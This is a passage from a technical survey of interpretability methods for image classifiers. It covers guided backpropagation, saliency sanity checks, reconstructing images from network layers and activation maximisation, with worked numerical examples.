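The experiments with random weights matched the theory. Nie and colleagues gave a photograph of a tabby cat to a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient and the deconvolutional network produced noise. When they added max pooling, the deconvolutional network produced a cat as well. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller photograph, guided backpropagation produced a worse-looking image than in a convolutional network with 64 filters.

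Depth made little difference. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network reproduced the photograph in fine detail. With trained weights, they lost part of the background and kept mostly the edges of the animal.

Nie and colleagues explain this partial recovery by noting that trained filters do not cover all directions evenly. Many first-layer filters detect edges, so a patch without an edge may excite none of them and be missing from the picture. Later convolutional layers remove more patches. This filtering depends on what the network has learned, but not on the class we ask about.

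Their argument that the class doesn't matter is weaker for trained networks than for random ones. They compared two units in the first fully connected layer, found that the histograms of their weights were nearly the same, and concluded that all units in the layer would have nearly the same picture. But two units can have the same histogram even if their large and small weights apply to entirely different inputs. The claim about trained networks therefore depends on the experiments.

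In the largest of these, Nie and colleagues chose two classes at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, made a picture for each class, and measured the distance between the two pictures. In both the random and the trained VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvolutional network. This is good evidence that the latter two methods ignore the class, but only weak evidence that the gradient marks the right pixels, because a method that drew fresh noise for every class would also produce a large distance. The gradient's distance was large even in the random network, which had learned no classes.

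The result also seems to conflict with Mahendran and Vedaldi's test, in which the gradient's picture barely changed either. Nie and colleagues cite them as having found the gradient sensitive to the class, which does not match the house experiment. The two findings may still be compatible, because Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the overall look of the pictures. Two noisy gradients can cover the same object while differing at almost every pixel, and a pixel-by-pixel distance counts all those differences.

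Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient picture changed considerably, but the other two still showed the same panda.

Finally, they tested networks that had only some of VGG-16's trained weights, with the rest left random. When they loaded the trained weights from the bottom up, each additional stage of convolutional layers removed more of the background from guided backpropagation's picture. Once they reached the fifth stage, loading the remaining weights made almost no difference. They also randomised single layers of the trained network. Randomising the first layer blurred the picture. Randomising a layer in the third stage left the picture sharp but showed much of the background, and randomising one in the fifth hardly made it worse. Guided backpropagation's picture therefore depends on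 the trained weights, but mainly on those in the early layers.

### Randomising the weights layer by layer

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this kind of experiment into a general test. If a picture explains what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones. They randomised the layers of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, one after another from the top down, and compared each new picture with the original. They did the same with small networks for digits and clothing. The pictures made with the gradient changed, while those made with guided backpropagation stayed the same even after they had randomised every layer.

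That last result conflicts with Nie and colleagues' findings on partly trained networks, and part of it came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report in *When Explanations Lie* that they confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the pictures from changing when the early layers were randomised. In their own test on VGG-16, guided backpropagation's picture still did not change when they randomised the last layer. The finding therefore holds for the last layer, which produces the class scores, but not for the network as a whole.

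In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation's picture did change but still marked most of the digit as important. Someone who saw only this picture could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

They also ran a plain edge detector, a program that marks sudden changes in brightness without using a network. Its output looked strikingly similar to guided backpropagation's, but Nie and colleagues observed that guided backpropagation in a trained network also removes some of the background, which an edge detector can't do.

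Even the gradient of an untrained network can show the edges in an image. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that slides one random 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the surrounding ReLUs are on. In a uniform region they are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge the pattern of active ReLUs changes, which produces a line in the picture.

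Multiplying the gradient by the image, to get each pixel's contribution, brings in still more of the image. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised many layers of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible in these products because the bird was in the input image. But the signs of the products became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, a change that is hidden when only absolute values are displayed.

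### Signals that converge on the way down

Sixt and colleagues investigated why the last layers have so little influence. Their proof covers rules that pass down only positive contributions, such as one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a unit's activation among its inputs. With these rules, every layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices sends every starting signal in the same direction.

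Suppose every layer has two units, and each passes two thirds of its signal to the unit directly below and one third to that unit's neighbour. A signal of (1, 0) becomes (0.67, 0.33), then (0.56, 0.44), (0.52, 0.48) and (0.51, 0.49). A signal of (0, 1) gives the same pairs with the numbers swapped. After four layers, the two signals are almost equal, so they barely show where each started. The ordinary gradient uses matrices with negative entries, which don't guarantee this averaging.

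The proof does not cover guided backpropagation or the deconvolutional network, because their filters keep their negative weights and the backward ReLU stops the downward path from being a product of matrices. For these methods, Sixt and colleagues rely on measurements and on Nie and colleagues' theory.

In one measurement on 200 ImageNet photographs, two random signals were sent from the top of a network, either VGG-16 or ResNet-50, down to the pixels. Their directions were compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions match. With nearly all the modified rules, including guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network, the cosine rose to at least 0.99. The exception was DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative signals affect each other.

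They also compared the picture for the correct class with the picture for a random class, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical pictures. The index was close to 1 for the methods whose signals converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest, including the gradient. The best supported finding about guided backpropagation is that its pictures are insensitive to the class, since both this comparison and the distances over 10,000 photographs support it.

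### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that when a picture changes little after a network's weights are randomised, the cause may be the choice of photographs rather than a fault in the method. If a photograph has one object in the middle, a good explanation of the trained network would mark that object, and a random network may respond mostly to it as well.

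They designed tasks in which the right answer differs from the most visible object. In one, they placed two small ImageNet photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. The network was about 77% accurate. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso when applied to this network, but marked both halves when applied to a random network or one trained on ordinary ImageNet. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to images of handwritten digits. Guided backpropagation marked either the shape or the digit, depending on which the network had been trained to recognise.

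These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network altogether, but they do not show that it responds to the class, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks rather than different classes in one network. A network trained to ignore baboons can filter them out in its convolutional layers, and Nie and colleagues had already found that guided backpropagation's picture reflects this kind of filtering. A stricter test would be to take one network that recognises both espressos and baboons, generate a picture for each class, and check whether the emphasis moves.

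Binder and colleagues object that randomising a network from the top down tends to preserve the scale of its activations (summarised in Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*). Units with large activations therefore keep contributing strongly, and the picture may stay the same for that reason. They also found that methods that do badly in randomisation tests can do well in tests that cover the marked pixels and measure how the network's answer changes.

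Zheng and colleagues tested the explanation about large activations on a trained VGG-16. They projected the largest 10% of a layer's activations and the smallest 10% of those above zero, and compared both pictures with the image. For high layers, the two pictures matched the image equally well, which suggests that large activations are not the cause.

Zheng and colleagues offer a broader version of Nie and colleagues' theory, in which the random weights need not follow a normal distribution as long as the filters are equally likely to point in any direction. When they drew weights from a ring, which has this property, guided backpropagation recovered the image as well as it did with normal weights. Recovery was clearly worse when they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the filters favour some directions.

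They also removed weights from the upper layers instead of randomising them, for example by keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, and much of the picture disappeared. So guided backpropagation can be sensitive to the upper layers. Randomising their weights has little effect because random filters average out to the image just as well as trained ones.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that these pictures show the information the network uses rather than how important each pixel is. As evidence, they fed guided backpropagation's pictures back into a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network's classifications were more often correct when a picture produced much the same class score as the original image. But an exact copy of the image would get a perfect score on this measure, so a high score doesn't show that a picture is a good explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*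 (2026), a classification of attribution methods, still gives guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails randomisation tests.

### Units in the middle layers

Most of these tests start from a class score, but Zeiler and Fergus mainly used their pictures to study feature maps in layers 2 to 5. A signal from layer 3 passes through fewer layers than one from a class score, so there are fewer layers where information about its starting point can be lost.

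Averaging also requires a unit to combine many filters, and its weights on them must be unrelated to what they detect. A trained unit with a few strong inputs doesn't meet this condition. In the five-pixel network, guided backpropagation for image A gives (0, 1, −1, 1, −1) for a second-layer unit with weights 1 and 1, and (0, 1, −1, 0, 0) for one with weights 1 and 0. Both pictures use the same image, switches and mask, but the second correctly leaves out the edge that has no effect on the unit.

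Zheng and colleagues' comparison of large and small activations supports the same conclusion. Their choice of starting activations mattered in the lowest layers but not in the high ones. However, each of their pictures combined many units, so the comparison provides little evidence about any single unit.

The strongest evidence against back-projected pictures of single units below the class scores is Mahendran and Vedaldi's test on AlexNet's last pooling layer, where changing the unit made little difference to the picture. They judged this by eye, and that layer sits above all five convolutional layers. Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion check used a fifth-layer feature map, but only the most active one in each photograph, so it couldn't show whether another map would have given the same picture. A better test for a middle layer would compare the pictures from several feature maps at the same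 position in one photograph. If the pictures differ, covering a part of the photograph that only one picture marks should lower that map's activation more than the others'.

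## How much of an image can be recovered from a deep layer?

Inversion means trying to recover an image from all the activations of one layer, which together may determine most of the image. Unlike back-projection, it uses no switches or ReLU masks from the layers below, so it is the better way to find out what pooling and rectification discard. If two images produce the same activations throughout a layer, no method can determine from those activations alone which image the network received.

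Every step in the five-pixel example loses information. Image A, (0, 3, 0, 2, 0), gives the responses −3, 3, −2 and 2. These determine the difference between every pair of neighbouring pixels but not the overall brightness, because the filter (1, −1) gives the same responses if all five pixels rise by the same amount. The ReLU turns −3 and −2 into zeros, which removes the sizes of the two dark-to-bright steps. Max pooling then leaves only 3 and 2. From these we know that the brightness drops by 3 somewhere among the first three pixels and by 2 somewhere among the last three, but not exactly where. A real layer usually loses less because it applies many filters at each position, and some can preserve information that others lose.

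### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, search for an image whose activations match the given ones. If Φ₀ stands for the given activations and Φ(x) for those of a candidate image *x*, they look for the *x* that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + μ Σ |xᵢ|⁶ + λ V(x).

The fraction measures the mismatch in the activations. The sum of sixth powers keeps pixel values within a normal range, and *V* is the total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels:

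V(x) = Σ [(right − pixel)² + (below − pixel)²]^(β/2),

where "right" and "below" are the values of the pixel's neighbours. With β = 1, a rise in brightness from 0 to 6 along a row costs 6, whether it happens in one step or in six steps of 1. With β = 2, the single step costs 36 and the six small steps still cost 6. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in the pictures when the network skipped or pooled positions. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes but washed out the edges.

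The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient for a few hundred steps. Computing the gradient requires backpropagation through every layer, including max pooling. If the penalty is too weak, an image recovered from a deep layer can match the activations closely but barely resemble a photograph.

Suppose we invert the pooled values 3 and 2 from the five-pixel example with β = 2, and set the darkest pixel to 0. Four images match the values exactly and have the lowest possible total variation, 9 + 4 = 13:

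- 5, 5, 2, 2, 0
- 5, 5, 2, 0, 0
- 5, 2, 2, 2, 0
- 5, 2, 2, 0, 0

The starting noise determines which image the search finds, so Mahendran and Vedaldi run it several times from different noise. The layer doesn't record whatever varies between the results. None of the results looks much like image A, whose total variation is 26, because the penalty on total variation replaces the lost dark-to-bright steps with flat areas.

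### Errors for each layer of AlexNet

They tested the method on 100 ImageNet photographs and a close copy of AlexNet. The table gives the distance between the activations of the recovered image and those of the original photograph, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs. All figures were obtained with the same weak total variation penalty.

| Layer | After the filters | After the ReLU | After max pooling |
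|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 11.3% | 21.9% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 12.9% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 16.5% | no pooling |
| 4 | 14.9% | 13.8% | no pooling |
| 5 | 12.6% | 15.6% | 16.6% |
| 6, fully connected | 12.4% | 15.8% | no pooling |
| 7, fully connected | 12.8% | 10.5% | no pooling |
| 8, class scores | 5.3% | no ReLU | no pooling |

The original photograph would have an error of zero in every row, so the error measures only how far the search and the penalty left the reconstruction from a match. The error nearly doubles at the first pooling step, but that increase doesn't measure how much information pooling destroys. The class scores have the lowest error because a great many images produce nearly the same 1,000 numbers, which makes them easy to match.

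The recovered images are more informative than the errors. To make them easier to interpret, Mahendran and Vedaldi used a penalty ten times as strong for the middle layers and a hundred times as strong from the fifth layer on. Images recovered from the convolutional layers were faithful to the photograph but grew fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers showed similar parts, but rearranged. A flamingo, for example, appeared several times at different positions and sizes.

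Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, also checked how AlexNet classified the recovered images. When they chose the penalty to suit each layer, AlexNet gave the recovered image the same class as the original over 80% of the time for most layers. They also recovered images from VGG-16. Four images from one of its last convolutional layers showed a spoonbill with its legs in slightly different positions, so the layer's activations must be nearly the same for these poses.

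VGG-16 also kept finer details than AlexNet, such as the eyes and nose of a fox, in its fifth group of convolutional layers. At that depth, neighbouring units in both networks are 16 pixels apart in the image. VGG-16 reaches that spacing with four max pooling steps, while AlexNet uses two, plus a first layer with a stride of 4. The networks differ in other ways too, but this comparison doesn't suggest that more max pooling means less detail.

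### Training a network to predict the image

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate network, called a decoder, for each layer of AlexNet to turn that layer's activations back into an image. They trained the decoders on ImageNet photographs and left AlexNet unchanged. Each decoder learned to minimise the squared difference between its output and the photograph, pixel by pixel.

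If several images could have produced the same activations, the squared error is lowest when the decoder outputs their average. In the four images recovered from the activations 3 and 2, the second pixel is 5 in two images and 2 in the other two. A decoder that always predicts 2 has a squared error of 9 for half of the images and 0 for the rest, which averages 4.5. If it predicts 3.5, the squared error is always 2.25, the lowest average possible. Averaging every pixel this way gives (5, 3.5, 2, 1, 0), a smooth ramp instead of two sharp steps.

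The prediction is therefore sharp where the possible images agree and blurred where they differ, so Dosovitskiy and Brox take blur as a sign of invariance. For photographs, the average gives more weight to the more common images. Blur can also come from a decoder that is too small or poorly trained, so it gives only an upper limit on how much the layer has lost. The average image also need not reproduce the activations it was predicted from. For example, the ramp would give pooled values of 1.5 and 1, not 3 and 2.

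Images decoded from AlexNet's convolutional layers looked very similar to the photographs, but fine details faded as the layers got deeper. The pixel error roughly doubled between the fifth convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer. The decoder recovered the colours and the approximate positions of large objects even from the class scores.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's search gave sharper images than the decoder for the fully connected layers, but with the wrong colours and positions. This is probably partly because the search can return any smooth image that roughly matches the activations, even one that doesn't look like a real photograph, while the decoder has learned which kinds of photograph usually go with which activations. Colour may also depend on small differences between activations, which an approximate match would miss.

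Dosovitskiy and Brox also tested how much the sizes of the activations matter. They replaced every nonzero activation in the first fully connected layer with the same positive number, and the decoded image hardly changed. Nearly everything the decoder could recover therefore came from which ReLUs were on. Although rectification discards the sizes of negative values, the positions of the zeros it leaves still carry information about the image.

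### What the decoder adds from other images

A decoder trained on a million photographs can fill in details that are not in the activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this with HOG, an older, hand-designed description of an image that records the directions of its edges. They computed HOG from grey-scale images, so it contained no colour, and trained a decoder to predict the colour photograph. The decoder usually coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, left some people grey, and occasionally produced a wrong colour.

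This knowledge partly explains why the decoder's images were much closer to the originals than those from Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. For HOG, the decoder's pixel error was 0.24 and the search's was 0.63, where 1 is the average distance between two photographs. Another reason is that the decoder was trained to minimise this error, whereas the search minimises the mismatch in the features.

The correct colours recovered from AlexNet's class scores might likewise be guesses. To check this, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the colour of a red apple in a photograph to green and then to blue. AlexNet classified the three versions as a pomegranate, a Granny Smith apple and a croquet ball, and the decoder recovered the right colour each time. Since ordinary photographs contain no blue apples, the decoder must have taken the blue from the class scores.

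They then separated the five highest scores from the other 995, and found that the decoded image depended more on the other 995. The scores of classes to which AlexNet gives almost no probability therefore contain much of the information about what the image looks like.

### How much of the loss is due to pooling

The decoder results don't separate the effect of pooling from that of the learned filters. Dosovitskiy and Brox came closer to separating them by training AlexNet's weights together with the decoder to reproduce the input, making the whole system an autoencoder. It kept AlexNet's max pooling and layer sizes but ended up with different weights.

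The autoencoder reproduced the photograph almost perfectly from the pooled output of the fifth layer, which has 9,216 numbers, about a seventeenth as many as the image has pixel values. Three max pooling steps therefore do not prevent a good reconstruction. Much of the information that ordinary AlexNet loses by the fifth layer must be lost because of the weights it learned for classification, although pooling may lose more information when combined with those weights than with the autoencoder's.

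Surprisingly, the autoencoder reconstructed images less accurately from the first layer than from the fourth. Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute this to the first layer's stride of 4 and the pooling that follows it. A deeper system can make up for some of the lost information because it has more layers to learn what photographs look like. They also report, without figures, that removing the stride of 4 greatly reduced the error, which suggests that the stride contributes more to the error than the pooling does.

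### When pooled values determine the image

Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013), in *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations*, gave conditions under which a layer loses no information. The output of a layer of filters and ReLUs determines the image if, for every possible image, the active filters alone are enough to determine it. For images with *N* pixel values and a layer without biases, this takes at least 2*N* filters, counting each position of a filter separately, because no filter is active for both an image and its negative, and each needs at least *N* active filters. *N* independent filters and their negatives meet this minimum.

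For pooling, Bruna and colleagues leave out the ReLU and take the largest absolute value in each window. An image and its negative then give the same pooled values, so at best the image can be recovered up to its sign. They prove that this is possible, with probability 1, if the filters have random weights and there are at least 4*N* separate windows. The same holds for averaging absolute values. Window size doesn't determine whether recovery is possible, but it affects how much small errors in the pooled values can change the result.

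We can see why 4*N* windows are enough by supposing that two images, *x* and *y*, give the same pooled values. Their switches either match in at least half the windows or differ in at least half.

1. If at least 2*N* windows have different switches, each gives an equation between one random filter's response to *x* and another's response to *y*. That makes at least 2*N* equations for 2*N* unknown pixel values, and with random weights only two blank images satisfy them all.
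2. If at least 2*N* windows have the same switches, each filter picked by a switch gives *x* and *y* responses of equal size. It therefore gives zero for either x − y or x + y. At least *N* of the filters must give zero for the same one, and *N* random filters do that only if it is blank. So *y* is either *x* or its negative.

Zeiler and Fergus's first layer doesn't meet this condition. It has 290,400 pooled values, fewer than 4*N*, which is 602,112. Its filters also aren't random, and its windows overlap. But 4*N* values are only a sufficient number, and Bruna and colleagues' experiments suggest that far fewer can be enough for natural images.

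The recovery method alternated between estimating how the responses within each window were arranged and solving for the image. It started from the ten training examples with the most similar pooled values. For patches of 256 pixels, 330 pooled values gave an average similarity of 0.97, where 1 is perfect recovery up to sign and contrast. PhaseLift, a general method that uses no training examples, reached 0.39. Knowing what images usually look like therefore made up for having only about 1.3 pooled values per pixel.

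Max pooling and average pooling were about equally hard to invert. With random filters and random starting guesses, a ReLU before the pooling even made recovery easier. Bruna and colleagues caution that a different algorithm might give different results. Still, the finding contrasts strikingly with Zeiler and Fergus's projections of a horse, which had no discernible structure with average pooling. Back-projection requires recorded positions, which inversion can recover from many overlapping filters.

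### A classifier that can be run backwards

Since classification requires a network to ignore differences between images of the same class, we might expect an accurate network to have to discard information along the way. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a network that keeps all of it until the last stage. Each block splits its numbers into two halves, *p* and *q*, and computes

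new p = q, new q = p + F(q),

where *F* consists of ordinary convolutions and ReLUs. To run the block backwards, we take *q* from the new *p*, compute F(q) again and subtract it from the new *q*. For example, let F(q) = max(3q − 4, 0), p = 5 and q = 2. Then F(q) is 2 and the block outputs 2 and 7. Going backwards, q = 2 and p = 7 − 2 = 5. The block is invertible even though *F* isn't.

Max pooling and strides would still lose information, so Jacobsen and colleagues replaced them with a reshuffling step that turns each 2 by 2 block of a feature map into four channels at one position. This shrinks the maps as pooling would, but keeps every value.

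| Network | Top-1 error on ImageNet | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet, partly reversible | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, wide | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, small | 26.7% | 29 million |

In the small version, every layer holds exactly 150,528 numbers, as many as the image. Only the final stage, which averages each feature map over its positions and computes the class scores, loses information. The wide version matches ResNet's accuracy, so accurate classification doesn't require the intermediate layers to discard information. However, the wide version needs about seven times as many weights as ResNet, and the small version's error rate is 2 percentage points higher. Jacobsen and colleagues think further tuning could probably narrow this gap.

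An image can also be hard to recover even when the network keeps all the information about it. Jacobsen and colleagues designed their network to have an exact inverse, but some small changes in the activations produce large changes in the recovered image. A person or decoder with only approximate activations may therefore be unable to recover part of the image.

### Decoders for current vision encoders

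Many image systems now rely on pretrained vision transformers, called encoders, to turn an image into a grid of feature lists. Researchers long assumed that these encoders keep an image's meaning but lose its details. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* by training decoders for three encoders whose weights they left unchanged.

The results were measured with rFID, which compares the set of reconstructions with the set of originals, using statistics of features that another network computes. A score of 0 would mean the two sets have identical statistics. SD-VAE, a standard autoencoder in image generators, was included for comparison.

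| Encoder | What it was trained to do | rFID |
|---|---|---|
| MAE-B | fill in hidden parts of images | 0.16 |
| DINOv2-B | learn features from images without labels | 0.49 |
| SigLIP2-B | match images with text | 0.53 |
| SD-VAE | reconstruct images from a compressed form | 0.62 |

All three encoders did better than SD-VAE, and the one trained to predict missing pixels did best by far. As with AlexNet and its autoencoder version, how much a decoder can recover depends heavily on what the network learned to do.

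The comparison with SD-VAE favors the encoders, though, because they have 48 times as many numbers in which to store detail. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, each encoder produces 256 lists of 768 numbers, or 196,608 in total, the same as the number of pixel values. SD-VAE compresses the same image to 4,096 numbers.

A good rFID also doesn't prove that a reconstruction's details are correct. Zheng and colleagues trained their decoders partly with an adversarial loss, which penalises images that another network can tell apart from real photographs. A blurred average is easy to tell apart, so this training favours sharp, plausible fur even if the encoder's output doesn't contain the exact hairs. With such a decoder, blur is no longer a reliable sign of what a layer has lost. When Zheng and colleagues gave DINOv2-B's unchanged output to a larger decoder, rFID improved from 0.58 to 0.49. The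 larger decoder may have used the features better or filled in missing detail more convincingly, and we can't tell which from rFID.

These decoders used only the last layer of the encoder. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* that the reconstructions were still worse than those from specialised autoencoders. They instead summed the outputs of the last several layers, without changing the encoder or the amount of data passed to the decoder, and report much better reconstructions. In their visualisations, early and middle layers keep finer spatial structure, while later layers emphasise the image's overall content. The last layer of a modern encoder therefore seems to lose some detail, or at least make it harder to decode, even without the max pooling used in older networks.

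*Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) compares a single middle layer with sums of 7 layers and of 23 layers. It evaluates them with rFID and PSNR, which compares each reconstruction with the original photograph pixel by pixel. A decoder that produces convincing fur but puts every hair in the wrong place could score well on rFID but would score badly on PSNR.

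## What does optimising an image for a deep unit show?

Activation maximisation needs no switches and no starting photograph, so it has no input image to redraw. A program starts from random noise or a blank image, computes the gradient of the chosen unit's activation, and moves every pixel a small step in that direction:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x.

Here η sets the step size, and the network's weights stay fixed. After hundreds or thousands of steps the activation levels off, and the resulting image serves as the unit's picture. Erhan and colleagues, who named the method in 2009, also rescaled the image after each step to keep its length ‖x‖ at the average for the training images. The search needs a limit on length for the same reason as in the first layer.

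### One optimum in the first layer, several above it

When an image maximises the unit's activation among images of the same length, the gradient points along the image itself. Otherwise, the program could still raise the activation by changing the pattern without changing the length. Every solution is therefore a multiple of the unit's effective weights for that image.

A first-layer unit has the same weights for every image, so its only solution is a scaled copy of the filter, which also follows from the earlier Cauchy-Schwarz argument. A deep unit's effective weights change with the image, so several different images can be solutions, each matching the effective weights it produces.

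The five-pixel unit, with its filter (1, −1) and two max pooling windows, has four such images. The table shows where the search ends from each of five starting images when the program rescales the image to length 2 after each step.

| Starting image | Responses that pooling keeps | Final image | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0, 1, 0 | 2 and 4 | 0, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4 |
| 2, 0, 0, −1, 0 | 1 and 3 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 0 | 4 |
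| 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 and 4 | 1, −1, 0, 1, −1 | 4 |
| 0, 2, 0, −1, 0 | 2 and 3 | 0, 1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 | 2.83 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | none is positive | no change | 0 |

The first and fourth starting images differ only in pixel 4, but the fourth leads to a weaker image that no small change can improve. The last starting image gets brighter from left to right, so every response is negative. The gradient is therefore zero, and the search never moves. Both cases support Zeiler and Fergus's objection that the method needs careful initialisation.

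Erhan and colleagues found fewer optima than this example might suggest. They trained networks with three hidden layers on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels across. To their surprise, most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern for the third-layer units they display. When they gave each unit's best image to the other units, the images were mostly specific to the units they were made for.

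With patches 20 pixels across, the search no longer converged on a single image. Erhan and colleagues suspect this is because larger patches are too varied. Their networks had no pooling, so pooling can't be the only reason a unit has several best images.

When different starting images lead to different results, they suggest averaging the results, keeping the one that activates the unit most strongly, or showing them all. Averaging is risky because the first two final images in the table would cancel in the middle, as the gradients of images A and B did.

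### Images of a class

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Instead of fixing the image's length, they subtracted a penalty from the score of the chosen class and maximised

S(x) − λ‖x‖².

For a plain weighted sum, the solution is w/(2λ), which is again the filter, up to scale. The optimisation started from a blank image, and the average training photograph was added to the result. The pictures were recognisable, but each combined different aspects of an object's appearance. Starting from the same blank image every time gives the same result, so any other optima stay hidden.

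They maximised the class score rather than the probability, because a program can raise the probability by lowering the scores of other classes. If two classes score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%. Lowering the second score to −1 raises this to 95%, although the image contains no more evidence for the first class. Pictures made by maximising the probability were less clear. According to *Feature Visualization*, this may also be because probabilities are harder to optimise.

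### Measuring invariance around the optimum

Zeiler and Fergus also objected that a unit's best image gives no information about its invariances. Le and colleagues had proposed a remedy in 2010, and Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* explains it with examples. After finding the best image, the method computes the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the activation curves around that image. It then finds the directions in which the activation falls least and most, and makes a video of the image changing along each direction.

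Suppose a unit computes 4x₁² + 4x₂² + x₃² from three pixels. Among images of length 1, (1, 0, 0) gives the maximum activation, 4. Rotating this vector 30 degrees towards the second pixel's axis leaves the activation at 4, while the same rotation towards the third lowers it to 3.25. The unit is therefore invariant to the first change and sensitive to the second.

The Stanford examples come from a one-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The best image for one unit was a Gabor filter, and the invariant directions, along which the activation changed least, shifted, rotated and resized it. The activation fell fastest when the edges of the stripe rotated in opposite directions, so the unit seems to need parallel edges. Units with random weights could also have striped best images, but the Hessian showed that their invariant directions were often messy.

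Zeiler and Fergus reply that the invariances of higher layers are too complex for the Hessian to capture, because it gives only a quadratic approximation. The five-pixel unit shows two ways this approximation can fail.

A unit built from ReLUs and max pooling is linear within each region, so its second derivatives there are all zero. If we rotate the image (0, 1, −1, 1, −1) by 10 degrees, the activation falls from 4 to 3.94 whichever direction we choose, so the unit appears equally invariant to every change. The method also describes only the neighbourhood of one optimum. The same pattern shifted by one pixel, (1, −1, 1, −1, 0), excites the unit just as strongly, but the activation falls to 2.83 halfway between the two, so measurements near the first image would not reveal the second.

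### Why the images fill with fine noise

Maximising a deep unit's activation while limiting only the image's norm usually produces high-frequency noise, fine patterns that change from pixel to pixel. The unit responds strongly to them, but a person sees nothing recognisable. According to *Feature Visualization*, the causes are not fully understood, but strides and pooling seem to be important ones, because each leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

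Suppose three units read pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, all with weights of 1, and a unit above adds their outputs. Pixels 3 and 5 each count twice, so the gradient is

1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1.

The unit measures overall brightness, but changing the image along the unit's gradient produces stripes. The stripes raise the activation, so they reflect a real property of the unit. But they come from the stride of 2, not from anything the network learned about photographs.

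Max pooling adds to the problem by sending the gradient to only one position in each window. When the search starts from noise, these positions are scattered arbitrarily, and each step strengthens the responses that are already largest. In the five-pixel table, the starting image determined which responses pooling kept, and the search never changed that selection.

In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) connect the noise to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's answer. Both depend on the network's sensitivity to fine patterns that rarely occur in photographs.

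### Penalties, random shifts and Fourier coordinates

The simplest remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, as in inversion, or to blur the image after each step. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combines several such constraints to make clearer pictures for every layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe these constraints as blurring the image and setting pixels to zero if they have small values or little effect on the unit. Blurring also discourages real edges, and a smoothing filter that preserves edges reduces this problem slightly.

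Random transformations avoid some of the blur. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or resizes the image by a small random amount, so the image has to excite the unit in many slightly different positions. Averaging over these positions removes stripe patterns that depend on the stride. For example, if the gradient alternates 1, 2, 1, 2 in one position and 2, 1, 2, 1 after a one-pixel shift, the average is 1.5 everywhere.

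*Feature Visualization* uses shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. For AlexNet's "tree frog" class, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that random shifts produced larger and crisper structures. The resulting picture probably doesn't show how precisely a unit depends on position or angle, because these changes penalise images that work only in one exact position.

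Another technique adjusts the strengths of the waves in the image's Fourier transform instead of its pixels. The program scales these strengths so that coarse and fine waves have equal energy in typical photographs. Suppose it stores a fine wave's strength as ten times its real value. The chain rule makes the stored number's gradient ten times smaller, and converting the step back to the real strength divides it by ten again. The fine wave therefore grows 100 times more slowly than an unscaled coarse wave with the same gradient.

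This rescaling changes the path the search takes and which maximum it reaches first, but not which images are maxima. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the rescaling only speeds up the search or also changes the result.

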